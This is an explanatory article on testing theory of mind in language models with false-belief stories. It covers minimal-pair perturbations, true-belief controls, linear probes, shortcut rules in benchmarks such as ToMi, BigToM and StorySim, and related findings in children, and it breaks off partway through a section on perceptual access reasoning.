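# Minimal-pair story perturbations as tests of theory-of-mind representations

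## False-belief stories, belief answers and probes

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and desires to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested it in children with false-belief stories, in which something changes without a character noticing. The child then has to say what the character thinks or will do. More recently, researchers have given the same stories to large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. These models often answer correctly, but it is harder to establish whether they have kept track of what the character believes. One way to find out is to change a single detail of the story and see what happens to the model's answer or internal state.

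### Two stories and their answers

The two stories below come from a set assembled for language models in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023). Later researchers have reused and altered the stories many times.

John, Mark and a cat are in a room with a box and a basket. John puts the cat in the basket and leaves for school. While John is away, Mark moves the cat to the box, then goes to work. John comes home and doesn't know that the cat was moved. Where will he look for the cat?

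This is an unexpected-transfer story, in which an object moves while the protagonist is away. The protagonist is the character whose belief the question is about, here John. The reality answer is the object's actual location, which is "box" because the cat is in the box. The belief answer is where the protagonist thinks the object is, which is "basket" because John last saw the cat there and has had no reason to change his mind.

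An unexpected-contents story involves a mislabeled container rather than a moved object. For example, a bag labeled "chocolate" holds only popcorn. Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. The reality answer is "popcorn" and the belief answer is "chocolate". Sam makes the ordinary assumption that the label is accurate, so her belief is false from the moment she forms it, unlike John's, which was true at first.

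Kosinski collected both answers by giving the model unfinished sentences. After the cat story, it had to continue "The cat jumps out of the", which tests the real location, and separately "John will look for the cat in the", which tests the belief. He reset the model in between so that it could not draw on its earlier reply. Over 1,000 completions of each sentence, the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 completed the first with "box" every time and the second with "basket" 99.4% of the time. The first sentence is a necessary check, since a respondent that had missed the move would also answer "basket" to the second.

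Kosinski then gave GPT-4 the story one sentence at a time. After John put the cat in the basket, the model answered "basket" both for where the cat was and for where John would look for it. After Mark moved the cat to the box, the model changed its answer for the cat's location to "box" but still predicted that John would look in the basket. The answers differ only because John is not there to see the move.

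### Where the tasks come from

Wimmer and Perner introduced the unexpected-transfer task in 1983, with children between three and nine years old. According to their abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the children aged three to four pointed to the object's original location in both of two such stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Poor memory explains little of this, since the four-to-six-year-olds had forgotten the original location in only about 20% of the cases where they answered wrongly. Two years later, Baron-Cohen and colleagues simplified the task for use with autistic children. In their version, Anne moves something that Sally has put away, and many people call the whole family of tasks the Sally–Anne test.

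Perner, Leekam and Wimmer introduced the unexpected-contents task. In its familiar form, a child sees a tube of Smarties, expects sweets, finds pencils, and is then asked what another child will think is in the tube. Their paper, *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987), examined three alternative explanations for young children's failure: they forget the facts of the story, they do not grasp the expectation that misleads the other person, or they misunderstand the question. The younger three-year-olds still had trouble after the experimenters addressed all three.

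That work was about ruling out uninteresting reasons for failure. With language models the larger worry is about uninteresting reasons for success.

### Why one correct answer proves little

A respondent that always names the place where the object is not can get the right answer without considering John at all. The cat is in the box and the only other place in the story is the basket, so the respondent says "basket". Applied to contents, the same rule gives "chocolate" for the popcorn bag.

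A rule of this kind is a shortcut that gives the right answer on many stories without tracking what anyone believes. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, raised the possibility that a model could learn this pattern from repeated exposure to Sally–Anne stories in its training text. Testing with more standard stories would not expose the shortcut, because in each one the protagonist is mistaken and there are two candidate answers, so the belief answer is always the one that does not match reality.

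Test sets in language processing have had this problem for years. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, attribute it to systematic gaps in the data, which let simple decision rules score well. In one collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where it does. A model can use this pattern to answer correctly without learning to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

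The same worry applies to children. Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020), in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, discuss a similar shortcut that children may use, which is to assume that a person who did not see what happened will get it wrong. When there are only two places, getting it wrong means going to the empty one, which is the correct answer. Consistent with this proposal, many four- and five-year-olds who pass false-belief tasks fail apparently easier ones in which the protagonist turns out to be right. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, think that these easy questions merely confuse children, who suspect a trick. They point to an experiment in which one scenario contained two characters, one mistaken and one not. A child using the shortcut would answer correctly about the mistaken character and wrongly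 about the other, yet children who had already passed a false-belief test mostly answered correctly about both. That is decent evidence against the proposal, although the experimenters had not planned this analysis in advance, and the dispute was still going on in October 2026.

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter responding to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) conclude that success on isolated tasks is not enough to show that a language model has a theory of mind. They observe that people who have a theory of mind wrote the training text, so a model might reproduce the logic of belief from patterns in that text alone.

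### Changing one detail

The remedy is to test stories in pairs. A minimal pair is two stories that differ in one relevant detail and as little else as possible. A perturbation is the change that turns one story into the other, and its important property is how it should affect the belief answer.

An answer-changing perturbation should alter the belief answer. Ullman rewrote the popcorn story so that the bag is made of transparent plastic, and removed the remark that Sam cannot see inside. Sam still reads the label, which still says "chocolate", but she can now see the popcorn, so the belief answer becomes "popcorn". The shortcut still yields "chocolate", because the bag still contains no chocolate. A respondent that relies on the shortcut therefore gets the original story right and the altered one wrong.

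An answer-preserving perturbation should not change the belief answer. Ullman found an example by accident when an extra space slipped into his transparent-bag story, just before the sentence in which Sam finds the bag. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating. It favoured "popcorn" (58%) with normal spacing but "chocolate" (53%) with the extra space. The space doesn't change Sam's view of the bag, so at least one of those preferences cannot be based on a stable reading of her belief.

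Answer-preserving and answer-changing perturbations each detect a failure that the other can miss. A respondent that ignores small edits will do well on answer-preserving changes, and one that switches its answer whenever the wording looks unfamiliar will do well on answer-changing ones. Only a respondent that changes its answer when the belief changes, and keeps it otherwise, will do well on both.

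The method has a longer history outside theory of mind. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) traces it to psycholinguistics, where experimenters have long compared closely matched sentences to isolate what a reader responds to. In natural language processing, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to a test item that typically change its correct answer, such as changing "two" to "three" in the caption of a picture of two dogs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combined invariance tests with directional tests. In one invariance test, swapping one city for another in a tweet about an airline should not change how positive a program judges the tweet to be. In a directional test, adding "You are lame." should not make the judgement more positive.

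Gardner and colleagues also note that failing a contrast set shows that a model's decision boundary is wrong, but passing one cannot confirm that the boundary is right, because nobody can write out every nearby variant. The same limit applies to contrast sets made of stories.

### Activations and probes

Researchers can compare a model's internal activity as it processes each story in a pair, as well as its answers.

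A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises the numbers using the preceding text. The list for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose the traces of the animal if "baseball" came earlier. Activations are the numbers the model computes this way as it runs on a particular text. A researcher with access to the model can read every activation exactly, whereas a brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point.

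The raw numbers mean nothing to a human reader, and so researchers use probes. A probe is a simple classifier that they train to read one property from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results together with a constant. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* the constant, the probe computes

*w* · *h* + *b*

and returns one verdict when the total is above zero and the other when it is below. To find suitable weights, the researcher runs the model on many texts for which the property is known, records the activations at a chosen layer, and adjusts *w* and *b* until the verdicts fit. The real test comes with texts that played no part in the fitting. The language model itself stays the same throughout.

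Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe for truth. Bürger and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, on true and false statements and trained a linear classifier on the activations to distinguish them. With some extra processing of the activations, the classifier was correct on 94% of a separate set of clear-cut statements at layer 12. That layer therefore contained information about truth that a weighted sum could pick out. In later layers, the information was either gone or harder to separate.

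A belief probe works in the same way, with "basket" and "box" in place of "true" and "false". The researcher runs the model on many stories and trains the probe to recover the belief answer from each. The shortcut can work here too if every training story is a standard false-belief story with two places, because the belief answer is then always the place where the cat is not. Reversing the signs of a linear probe that detects the cat's real location, by replacing *w* with −*w* and *b* with −*b*, would turn it into a perfect detector of the belief answer. It would be just as accurate on new stories of the same type, without detecting anything about what John believes.

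### Correct answers and internal representations

Whether a model answers correctly is easily confused with whether it holds an internal representation of the protagonist's belief. Such a representation is a pattern in the model's activations that varies with what the protagonist believes, and not merely with where the object is or which words the story contains.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, draw a related distinction between matching people's answers and matching the computation that produces them. They think much of the disagreement over theory of mind in language models, including Ullman's objections to Kosinski's suggestion that it may have emerged there, arises because people don't specify which kind of matching they mean. They illustrate the distinction with the mirror test, which an animal or child with a red dot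 on its forehead passes by touching its own forehead rather than the reflection. An engineer could build a robot that passes by raising its arm to its forehead whenever red appears in view, but nobody would conclude that the robot recognises itself, or that children who pass must work as it does.

A model might represent John's belief even if it computes that belief in a way no person does. A correct answer is not enough to show that it has this representation, because the shortcut can produce the same answer without it. A wrong answer does not rule the representation out either. Keller and Eisenmann infer from the truth probe that a model can encode in its middle layers whether a statement is true and still output a false one. In the same way, a model could represent that John thinks the cat is in the basket and still write "box".

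## How a matched pair of stories is built

Anyone who alters a false-belief story has to know the right answer to the new version. Intuition is good enough for one simple story but unreliable for several hundred, or for changes whose effect on the protagonist is easy to misjudge. Builders therefore need a procedure that derives the correct answer to the belief question from the story itself, and that they can rerun after each change.

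### From events to the belief answer

The procedure begins by writing the story as an ordered list of events:

1. John puts the cat in the basket.
2. John leaves for school.
3. Mark moves the cat to the box.
4. Mark leaves for work.
5. John comes home.

An access record comes next. It lists which events each character has access to. A character has access to an event if they carry it out, see it, hear of it from someone they believe, or can infer it from what they see. John has access to event 1 because he put the cat there, but not to event 3 because he was at school. Mark has access to both. In a variant that Ullman tried, the cat's tail sticks out of the box when John comes home, so he can infer where the cat is even though nobody tells him about the move.

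Two lines then give the answers:

- reality answer = the place given by the last event that bears on where the object is
- belief answer = the place given by the last such event to which the protagonist had access

For John, the last such event is number 1, so the belief answer is "basket". For Mark, it is number 3, so the answer is "box". A belief is false when the believed location differs from the actual one, so missing an event is not enough to make it false. If Mark had moved the cat to the box and then back to the basket, John would have missed two events and still been right.

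Looks and phone calls go on the list as separate events. If John opens the box when he comes home, the list gains a sixth event, "John sees the cat in the box", and the rule gives "box".

Unexpected-contents stories need one more judgement, because a label is also a source of information and may be unreliable. In one of Kosinski's control stories, Sam looks into the bag of popcorn and then reads the label, which says "chocolate". Taken literally, the access rule gives "chocolate", since the label is the last thing she learned from, but she has seen the popcorn and has no reason to believe the label. The same problem arises in Ullman's version where a friend warns Sam about the label before she reads it. Kosinski places a similar warning after she reads it, so the literal rule works. The builder of a contents story therefore also has to decide which evidence outweighs which (sight over a label,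 a trusted warning over the label it concerns) and should write the decision down. Sensible readers who rank the evidence differently may disagree about the answer.

### Changing the access record, or leaving it alone

An answer-changing perturbation alters one entry in the access record, which changes the answer the rule gives. The simplest entry to change is presence, for example by having John stay in the room until Mark has moved the cat. To change sight, Ullman replaced the basket with a glass chest and the box with a transparent plastic one, so that John can see the cat when he walks in. To change testimony, he had Mark phone John to tell him about the move, and added that John believes him. A builder can also have Sam fill the bag with popcorn and write the misleading label herself, so that she knows what is inside despite the label.

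Literacy is a less clear-cut case. If Sam cannot read, she learns nothing from the label, and she cannot see into the bag either, so the rule returns no place or content. "Chocolate" is clearly wrong, but nothing in the story leads Sam to "popcorn", and Ullman requires only that she not believe the bag contains chocolate. A change like this removes a belief without replacing it, so if a question offers only "popcorn" and "chocolate", neither option is clearly right.

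The rest of the story has to agree with the new record. The original cat story includes a statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. That statement would be false in a version where he watches the move, and at best confusing in one where Mark phones him. Removing it from only one story of a pair would introduce a second difference, so it is safer to leave it out of both and let the events show what John knows.

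An answer-preserving perturbation leaves every entry as it was. For example, John can become Maria, the cat can become a set of keys, and the opening sentence can mention the basket before the box. The builder still runs the rule again, because a small edit may affect access without appearing to. Replacing "basket" with "hamper" does not affect access, but "glass chest" may let John see inside. Ullman also changed "in" to "on", which puts the cat on the box in plain view. The number of words changed is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer should change.

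### Four combinations of belief and reality

In a false-belief story with two places, a model can correctly answer where the protagonist thinks an object is by naming the place where it is not, without tracking beliefs. Adding a true-belief control, in which the protagonist's belief matches reality, distinguishes this shortcut from belief tracking because the shortcut then gives the wrong answer. For example, if Mark moves the cat to the box while John watches, "box" is both where the cat is and where John thinks it is.

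This pair still has a weakness because the reality answer is "box" in both stories. A model that favours baskets for cats would get the false-belief story right without tracking anyone's belief. Reversing each story, so that John first puts the cat in the box and Mark moves it to the basket, fixes this.

| Story | Cat starts in | Belief answer | Reality answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | basket | basket | box |
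| True-belief control | basket | box | box |
| False belief, reversed | box | box | basket |
| True-belief control, reversed | box | basket | basket |

Each combination of the two answers now occurs once. Let *b* be the belief answer and *r* the reality answer, each coded +1 for "basket" and −1 for "box". The product *b* × *r* is −1 in the false-belief stories and +1 in the controls. It averages zero over the four stories, so the cat's location carries no information about the belief answer, and any rule that uses only that location gets two of the four right. Kosinski's tasks follow the same plan but have three controls for each false-belief story, for eight stories per task.

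Pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which a respondent gets both stories right, shows the difference more clearly. The rule "where it is not" gets every false-belief story right and every control wrong, so it scores 50% by story and 0% by pair. Random guessing also scores 50% by story, but 25% by pair.

### Which shortcuts each version catches

Any rule based on reality alone fails the four-way design, but other rules pass it. The table below applies four shortcuts to six versions of the cat story. "First place" means where the cat was at the start. "Last place mentioned" means the container that the story names last, assuming the sentences follow the order of events and any phone call or glimpse of the cat names the box. In the version without a move, Mark only strokes the cat while John is out. The shortcut in the right-hand column, here called the absence rule, gives the first place if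 the character in the question was away and the real place otherwise.

| Version | Belief answer | First place | Last place mentioned | Where it is not | If absent, the first place, otherwise the real place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John absent at the move | basket | basket ✓ | box ✗ | basket ✓ | basket ✓ |
| John present at the move | box | basket ✗ | box ✓ | basket ✗ | box ✓ |
| John absent, but Mark tells him of the move | box | basket ✗ | box ✓ | basket ✗ | basket ✗ |
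| John absent, but sees the cat in the box on his return | box | basket ✗ | box ✓ | basket ✗ | basket ✗ |
| John absent, no move | basket | basket ✓ | basket ✓ | box ✗ | basket ✓ |
| Question about Mark, who moved the cat | box | basket ✗ | box ✓ | basket ✗ | box ✓ |

Most people would think first of the pair in the top two rows. It detects the rules "first place", "last place mentioned" and "where it is not", because each gives the right answer for one story and the wrong answer for the other. The absence rule gives the right answer for both. It also gives the right answer under reversal, in the version without a move and for the question about Mark. It fails only when John was away and then learns of the move. A test needs such stories to distinguish a respondent that tracks what John knows from one that only registers that he was out of the room.

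A model that always answers with the last place mentioned fails only on the original false-belief story. It would therefore score 83% on a test with equal numbers of all six versions, which might easily be mistaken for competence. Reordering the words fixes this, as in "Mark puts the cat in the box, after taking it out of the basket", which describes the same event but names the basket last.

Researchers have found that rules similar to the absence rule work on published test sets. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) turned the children's tasks into short stories with questions for neural networks. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) then presented a few rules that answered every question in stories of this kind. To predict where a character will look, the rules check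 whether the word "exited" appears after the sentence that first places the object, without checking who exited or whom the question is about. If the word appears, they return the object's last location before the final "exited". Otherwise, they return its last location in the story.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a similar rule in Hi-ToM, a set with nested questions such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. They became suspicious when a model they had trained did better on the most deeply nested questions than on the simple ones. Choosing the place where the object was when the outermost character (here Nathan) left the scene gives the right answer to 95% of the questions, and to 99% of those with three or four levels of belief. The rule is nearly correct for a single level, because a person who leaves and learns nothing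 more will go on believing what was true at the time, but with four levels it ignores three of the four people.

### Length, wording and order

Even when a pair of stories has the right answers, some feature of the text can reveal them. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) includes a pair about Natalie, Michal and a ring. In the false-belief version, Natalie puts the ring in box A and leaves, Michal moves it to box B, and Natalie returns. The true-belief version omits Natalie's leaving and return, so it is three sentences long instead of five and lacks the word "leaves". A classifier could tell such stories apart by length alone.

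Changing the order of two sentences avoids both problems:

- John puts the cat in the basket. John leaves for school. Mark moves the cat to the box.
- John puts the cat in the basket. Mark moves the cat to the box. John leaves for school.

The two versions contain the same words the same number of times, and both name the box last. The only remaining cue is whether John leaves before or after the move. Some cue is unavoidable, because two stories that give John different access must differ somewhere. But a builder can vary how John learns of the move. If he watches it in one pair, hears about it by phone in another and looks into the box in a third, no single surface feature goes with the answer in all three.

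The names of the places need the same care. Kosinski wrote his stories so that "popcorn" and "chocolate" occur equally often, in case a model just repeats the more common word. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, mention the object's starting and final locations equally often. They also counterbalance the order of mention, so that each order occurs equally often with each answer. The starting location may come first and last, first only, last only, or neither, and all four arrangements occur both when the character sees the move and when he does not. A model that always answers with the first place named, or always with the last, therefore does no better than chance. This matters most for controls, where the right answer is often the last thing the story mentions, which Shapira and colleagues suggest may be why the models they tested did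 reasonably well on true-belief stories.

Both candidate answers should appear in every version, including the ones without a move. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model (three billion parameters) answered questions about what one character believes another believes. When the item mentioned only one colour, so that repeating it was enough, the model was right 94% of the time. When the item mentioned two, accuracy fell to 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because the model tended to name the real colour. The experimenters also randomised the order of the clauses and reported accuracy separately for each order, treating a large gap as a sign that a model was echoing the last colour. Shapira and colleagues made a true-belief story by correcting the label on a container. They kept both words in the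 story by having the protagonist come in looking for the other item, which does not affect what he believes about the container.

After construction, a builder can search for shortcuts nobody anticipated. Zhong and colleagues gave a language model a small sample of each dataset and asked it to list rules that might predict the answers. They turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other items from the same dataset. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.05). A separate score measured how closely surface features, such as the length of an answer option or its overlap with the story, were associated with the correct answer. Four of the eight datasets they examined failed. They estimate that the language model finds about 80% of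 simple shortcuts, so a clean result is encouraging but not conclusive.

### Generating stories from templates

Writing pairs by hand is slow and checking them is even slower, so most large collections come from templates, which are story outlines with gaps for names, objects and events. The program that fills the gaps can keep the access record as it assembles the story.

Le and colleagues built a set called ToMi to replace the stories that their rules had solved. In the older stories, each type came from its own template, and true-belief stories never contained the word "exited", so that one word revealed the type. The ToMi generator uses a single random process for all types. According to Le and colleagues' pseudo-code, it picks a room, an object, two containers and two characters, then randomly chooses which character will move the object. The other character may leave before or after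 the move, and may come back to the same room or go to a different one. The program tracks everyone's beliefs throughout, classifies each story after generating it, and discards surplus stories until the types are equally common. It also inserts irrelevant material, such as a third character who comes in or a remark that someone dislikes the grapefruit.

Each ToMi story comes with six questions: where the object is, where it was at the beginning, where each of the two characters will look, and where each thinks the other will look. A story counts as solved only if all six answers are correct. The old rules still got 77.5% of ToMi's individual questions right but solved only 36.5% of its stories. Joint scoring also reveals failures that an average can hide. One neural network of the period averaged 77.2% because it did well on easy questions about the object's location, but it was right on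 only 12.6% of the questions about where a character with a false belief would look.

ToMi was among the four datasets that failed the audit by Zhong and colleagues. Its stories can also leave unclear what a character can perceive, as Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. For example, if a character returns to a room after someone has moved a potato into an envelope, the text doesn't state whether she can see the potato.

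BigToM, which Gandhi and colleagues built in response, makes a character's access to information explicit. Its stories follow a causal template in which a character wants something, perceives something, and forms a belief, and then an event changes the world. For example, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and believes that it contains oat milk. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. One more sentence establishes whether Noor sees the swap. If she does, the correct answer about her belief is "almond milk"; otherwise it is "oat milk". GPT-4 wrote a sentence for each slot of 200 such templates, and a program combined each template's sentences into 25 conditions, for 5,000 test items. Researchers later trained belief probes on these stories as well.

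When Noor misses the swap, the explicit sentence will often contain a word such as "not", and a respondent could learn to answer with the original milk whenever that word appears. One of BigToM's controls partly guards against this shortcut by replacing the swap with an event that has no bearing on the milk, such as a musician starting to play. Noor's belief then stays the same whether or not she notices the event.

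Gandhi and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on stories it had helped write. They defend this choice by arguing that knowing each fact of a situation differs from drawing the inference when one fact is missing, and they report that GPT-4 scored about as well on a set written by Anthropic's Claude 2. They also report that about 3% of the stories contain common-sense errors.

BigToM counts a false-belief answer as a success only if the model also passes the matching true-belief version, and its hardest condition shows why. There, the story leaves out whether Noor saw the swap, so the respondent has to infer her belief from what she does next. Without a worked example, GPT-4 was right on 86% of the true-belief versions and 53% of the false-belief versions, but it got both right for only 40% of the stories, close to the 39% minimum those scores allow. It got both wrong for about 1% and, since there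 were only two options, gave the same answer to both versions of the remaining 59%. In most cases, then, changing what Noor did had no effect on the belief GPT-4 attributed to her. People also found this condition hard, answering 82% of the true-belief versions and 72% of the false-belief versions correctly.

StorySim, a program described in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025), gives the builder more control over timing. It starts from a storyboard that specifies the characters, a map of the locations, the number of events, and a few key events with the step at which each must happen. The program fills in everything else at random without contradicting the storyboard. In the basic version, Bob and Alice meet in one room, Bob sees Alice go to a second room, and some time later she goes to a third while Bob is elsewhere. The question is where Bob thinks Alice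 is, and the correct answer is the second room. The instructions state explicitly that characters who share a location see where anyone who leaves it goes, and that characters in different locations do not see each other. StorySim also uses templates to write the sentences, because GPT-4 often broke the storyboard's constraints when Getachew and Saparov asked it to write the stories.

The main StorySim result compares a familiar story with unfamiliar ones of the same length. On a five-event story that copied the Sally–Anne test exactly, GPT-4 and R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were right every time. On random five-event stories, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 87%. Twelve students each answered 50 StorySim questions and averaged 96%, so the stories are not unreasonably hard for people. The drop is good evidence that success on the classic story overstated what these two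 models could do. The cause of the drop is unclear because the random stories differ from Sally–Anne in several ways. They are about where a person is, the setting is new, and the order of events is less predictable.

Getachew and Saparov came closer to a matched comparison by holding the story fixed and changing the question. In stories of 100 events, they asked where one character thinks a second thinks a third is, and separately where the third went when all three were in the same room. Both questions have the same answer, but only the first mentions anyone's thoughts. All the models did much worse on the first question, where GPT-5.4 was only nine points ahead of the far older GPT-4. Part of the gap between the two questions may have little to do with belief, because the model must find the relevant event among a hundred to answer the first question, while the second specifies which event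 to look for.

Using more than two rooms also makes wrong answers more informative. In the cat story, the only wrong answer available is the real location. In StorySim, a model may name Alice's real location, the room where she and Bob first met, or somewhere unrelated. Getachew and Saparov expected models to favour her latest location. They tested this by varying the delay before her last move, but found no significant evidence for it. When the models they analysed named a wrong room, it was most often the one where the characters had first met. In many other failures, the model named no room. GPT-4 frequently replied that it lacked enough information, and R1 ran out of space while retracing the story.

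## True-belief controls

Psychologists first used true-belief controls to check on children who failed false-belief tasks. A three-year-old who predicts that John will look for the cat in the box, where it was moved without his knowledge, may not understand false belief or may simply not have followed the story. If the same child answers correctly when John has watched the move, failure to follow the story becomes the less likely explanation. *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks* (Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy, 2017) reports that experimenters rarely gave the controls to older children, who they assumed would find them easy. With language models, researchers instead use the controls to check on models that succeed.

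### Kosinski's three controls

Kosinski released the first version of his study in February 2023, without true-belief controls. After reviewers objected, he rewrote the stories and added controls. The version published in 2024 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) has three controls for every false-belief story, plus a reversed version of each of the four stories.

Each control removes something that the false belief depends on. In the popcorn task, either Sam looks into the bag before she reads the label, the label correctly says "popcorn", or a cousin phones to tell her what is in the bag and she believes him. In the cat task, either John watches the move, Mark tells him about it, or nobody moves the cat.

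The table below shows the whole cat task. Each version starts with John putting the cat in the basket, except that the reversed versions swap the two containers throughout. After each story, the model completes one sentence about where the cat is and one about where John will look. The last four columns list the sixteen correct completions.

| Version | What happens next | Cat | John | Cat, reversed | John, reversed |
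|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | John goes to school. Mark moves the cat to the box and goes to work. John comes home. | box | basket | basket | box |
| Present protagonist | Mark moves the cat to the box in front of John. Both go to work, and John comes home later. | box | box | basket | basket |
| Informed protagonist | As in the false-belief version, but Mark then phones John and says where the cat is. John believes him. | box | box | basket | basket |
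| No transfer | John goes to school. Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back. John comes home. | basket | basket | box | box |

Kosinski reports GPT-4's completions for the first four stories and the reversed false-belief story. In the cat task, they were correct at least 99% of the time. One answer in the popcorn task was less consistent, with 11.5% of 1,000 completions having Sam tell a friend that she had found chocolate, even though she had looked inside the bag. These errors did not lower GPT-4's score, because Kosinski scored the models at the setting that makes their output least variable.

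### Scoring sixteen answers together

A model solves a task only if it gets all sixteen completions right. If it guessed between the two words each time, its chance of doing so would be

(1/2)¹⁶ = 1/65,536

and it could expect to solve 0.0006 of Kosinski's 40 tasks. A model that always knew where the cat was and guessed only about John would solve one task in 256.

Strict scoring matters even more against shortcuts than against guessing. A respondent that ignores John and always names the cat's real location gets all eight sentences about the cat right, and six of the eight about John, since he is mistaken in only two of the stories. It gets 14 out of 16 sentences right (88%) but solves no tasks under strict scoring. The absence rule, which considers only whether John was away for the move, also scores 14 out of 16, going wrong only when Mark phones.

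Kosinski tested eleven models that are now several generations old. Those with up to 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved none of the tasks, and neither did most of the older large models. GPT-3-davinci-003, from November 2022, and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, from March 2023, each solved 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, including 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks. The scoring may have been harsh on some answers, because a noncommittal one such as "valuable evidence" counted as wrong when the choice was between bullets and pills.

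GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after Kosinski rewrote the stories, and 20% after he also added the controls. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75% with both changes. Kosinski takes this contrast as a sign that GPT-4's predictions were robust and that superficial patterns may have helped the older model.

The fall from 60% to 20% is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks. Without controls, a false-belief story and its reversal make four prompts. A model that slips at random, equally often on every prompt, and gets all four right 60% of the time would get sixteen right with probability

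0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13

The score would drop to 13% even if the model found true beliefs no harder than false ones, and GPT-3-davinci-003 did slightly better than that. The same calculation lowers 95% to 81%, not far from GPT-4's 75%. A model can also have a low strict score despite high accuracy on single prompts. If it answers 90% of prompts correctly and its errors are independent, it solves only about 19% of tasks. Separate scores for each kind of story would show whether a model's errors are concentrated in the controls, as they must be if it always treats John's belief as false.

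### The exchange in PNAS

In a July 2025 letter in PNAS, Pang and colleagues raise a difficulty that controls cannot remove. If a model can reproduce the logic of belief from text written by people who have a theory of mind, it can do so for true beliefs as well as false ones.

Kosinski accepts that models train on similar stories, and calls this exposure "inevitable and central to our argument" because he proposes that models may acquire something like theory of mind from such text. He notes that children also seem to develop it partly through stories about people who see things differently. He adds that a model that had only memorised solutions would still need something similar to theory of mind to adapt them to the controls and reversals.

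That last step doesn't necessarily follow, because a model could adapt its answers using a rule about who was present and who received a phone call. But such a rule would have to cover every case in the table, and the more cases it covers, the less it differs from an account of what John knows. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether getting the pattern right is enough for theory of mind, regardless of what produces it. Kosinski leans towards Turing's view that there is no practical difference between having theory of mind and behaving as if one had it.

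### Children who pass one task and fail the other

Researchers eventually gave the controls to older children, with odd results. Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues (2010), in *True or False*, tested 188 children in three studies. Hedger and Fabricius (2011), in *True Belief Belies False Belief*, describe the tasks in detail. In one, a boy called Maxi sees his mother put his chocolate in a red cupboard and goes out to play. She takes it out, considers moving it to a green cupboard, and puts it back. Maxi returns, and the child being tested has to say where he will look.

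This is close to Kosinski's no-transfer control. Among three-year-olds, 86% chose the red cupboard. The share fell to 54% at four, then rose to 79% at five and 86% at six. The figure for five-year-olds is probably too high because, as Hedger and Fabricius point out, the experimenters' check questions had mentioned the correct cupboard twice as often as the other. A second study avoided this problem. In its version, Maxi watches the chocolate move, then leaves and returns, and about 65% of five-and-a-half-year-olds answered correctly.

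Children make even stranger errors on a contents task. The child finds a pencil in an M&M's bag, then watches the experimenter replace it with M&M's. When asked what a newcomer will think is inside, many four- and five-year-olds answer "a pencil", even though the bag no longer contains one and the packaging doesn't suggest one.

Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy found a deeper dip in a standard transfer control, where the protagonist watches the object move.

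| Age in years | Correct on the true-belief control |
|---|---|
| 3 | 67% |
| 3½ | 64% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 6 | 15% |
| 8 | 40% |
| 10 | 83% |

Each group had only 9 to 14 children, so the percentages for each group are rough, but the 36 children aged four to six were right only about 19% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The dip also appears in the wider literature, though it is less steep. *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* (Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, 2021) pooled 76 sets of results from 19 publications, covering 1,324 children. Average accuracy on true-belief transfer tasks was 87% at age three, 76% at four, 53% at five and 71% from age six up.

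These findings complicate Kosinski's remark that GPT-4 performed as well as six-year-olds. His figure for children comes from a meta-analysis of false-belief tasks, whereas GPT-4 also had to pass the controls. Many six-year-olds would fail a test that included them, so GPT-4 had to meet a harder standard than the children did.

### "Did not see, so will be wrong"

Fabricius and his co-authors think that children of four and five pass false-belief tasks without understanding belief. On their account, children at this age use perceptual access reasoning, which consists of two rules:

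1. Someone who sees a thing knows about it, and someone who does not see it does not know.
2. Someone who knows will act correctly, and someone who does not know will act incorrectly.

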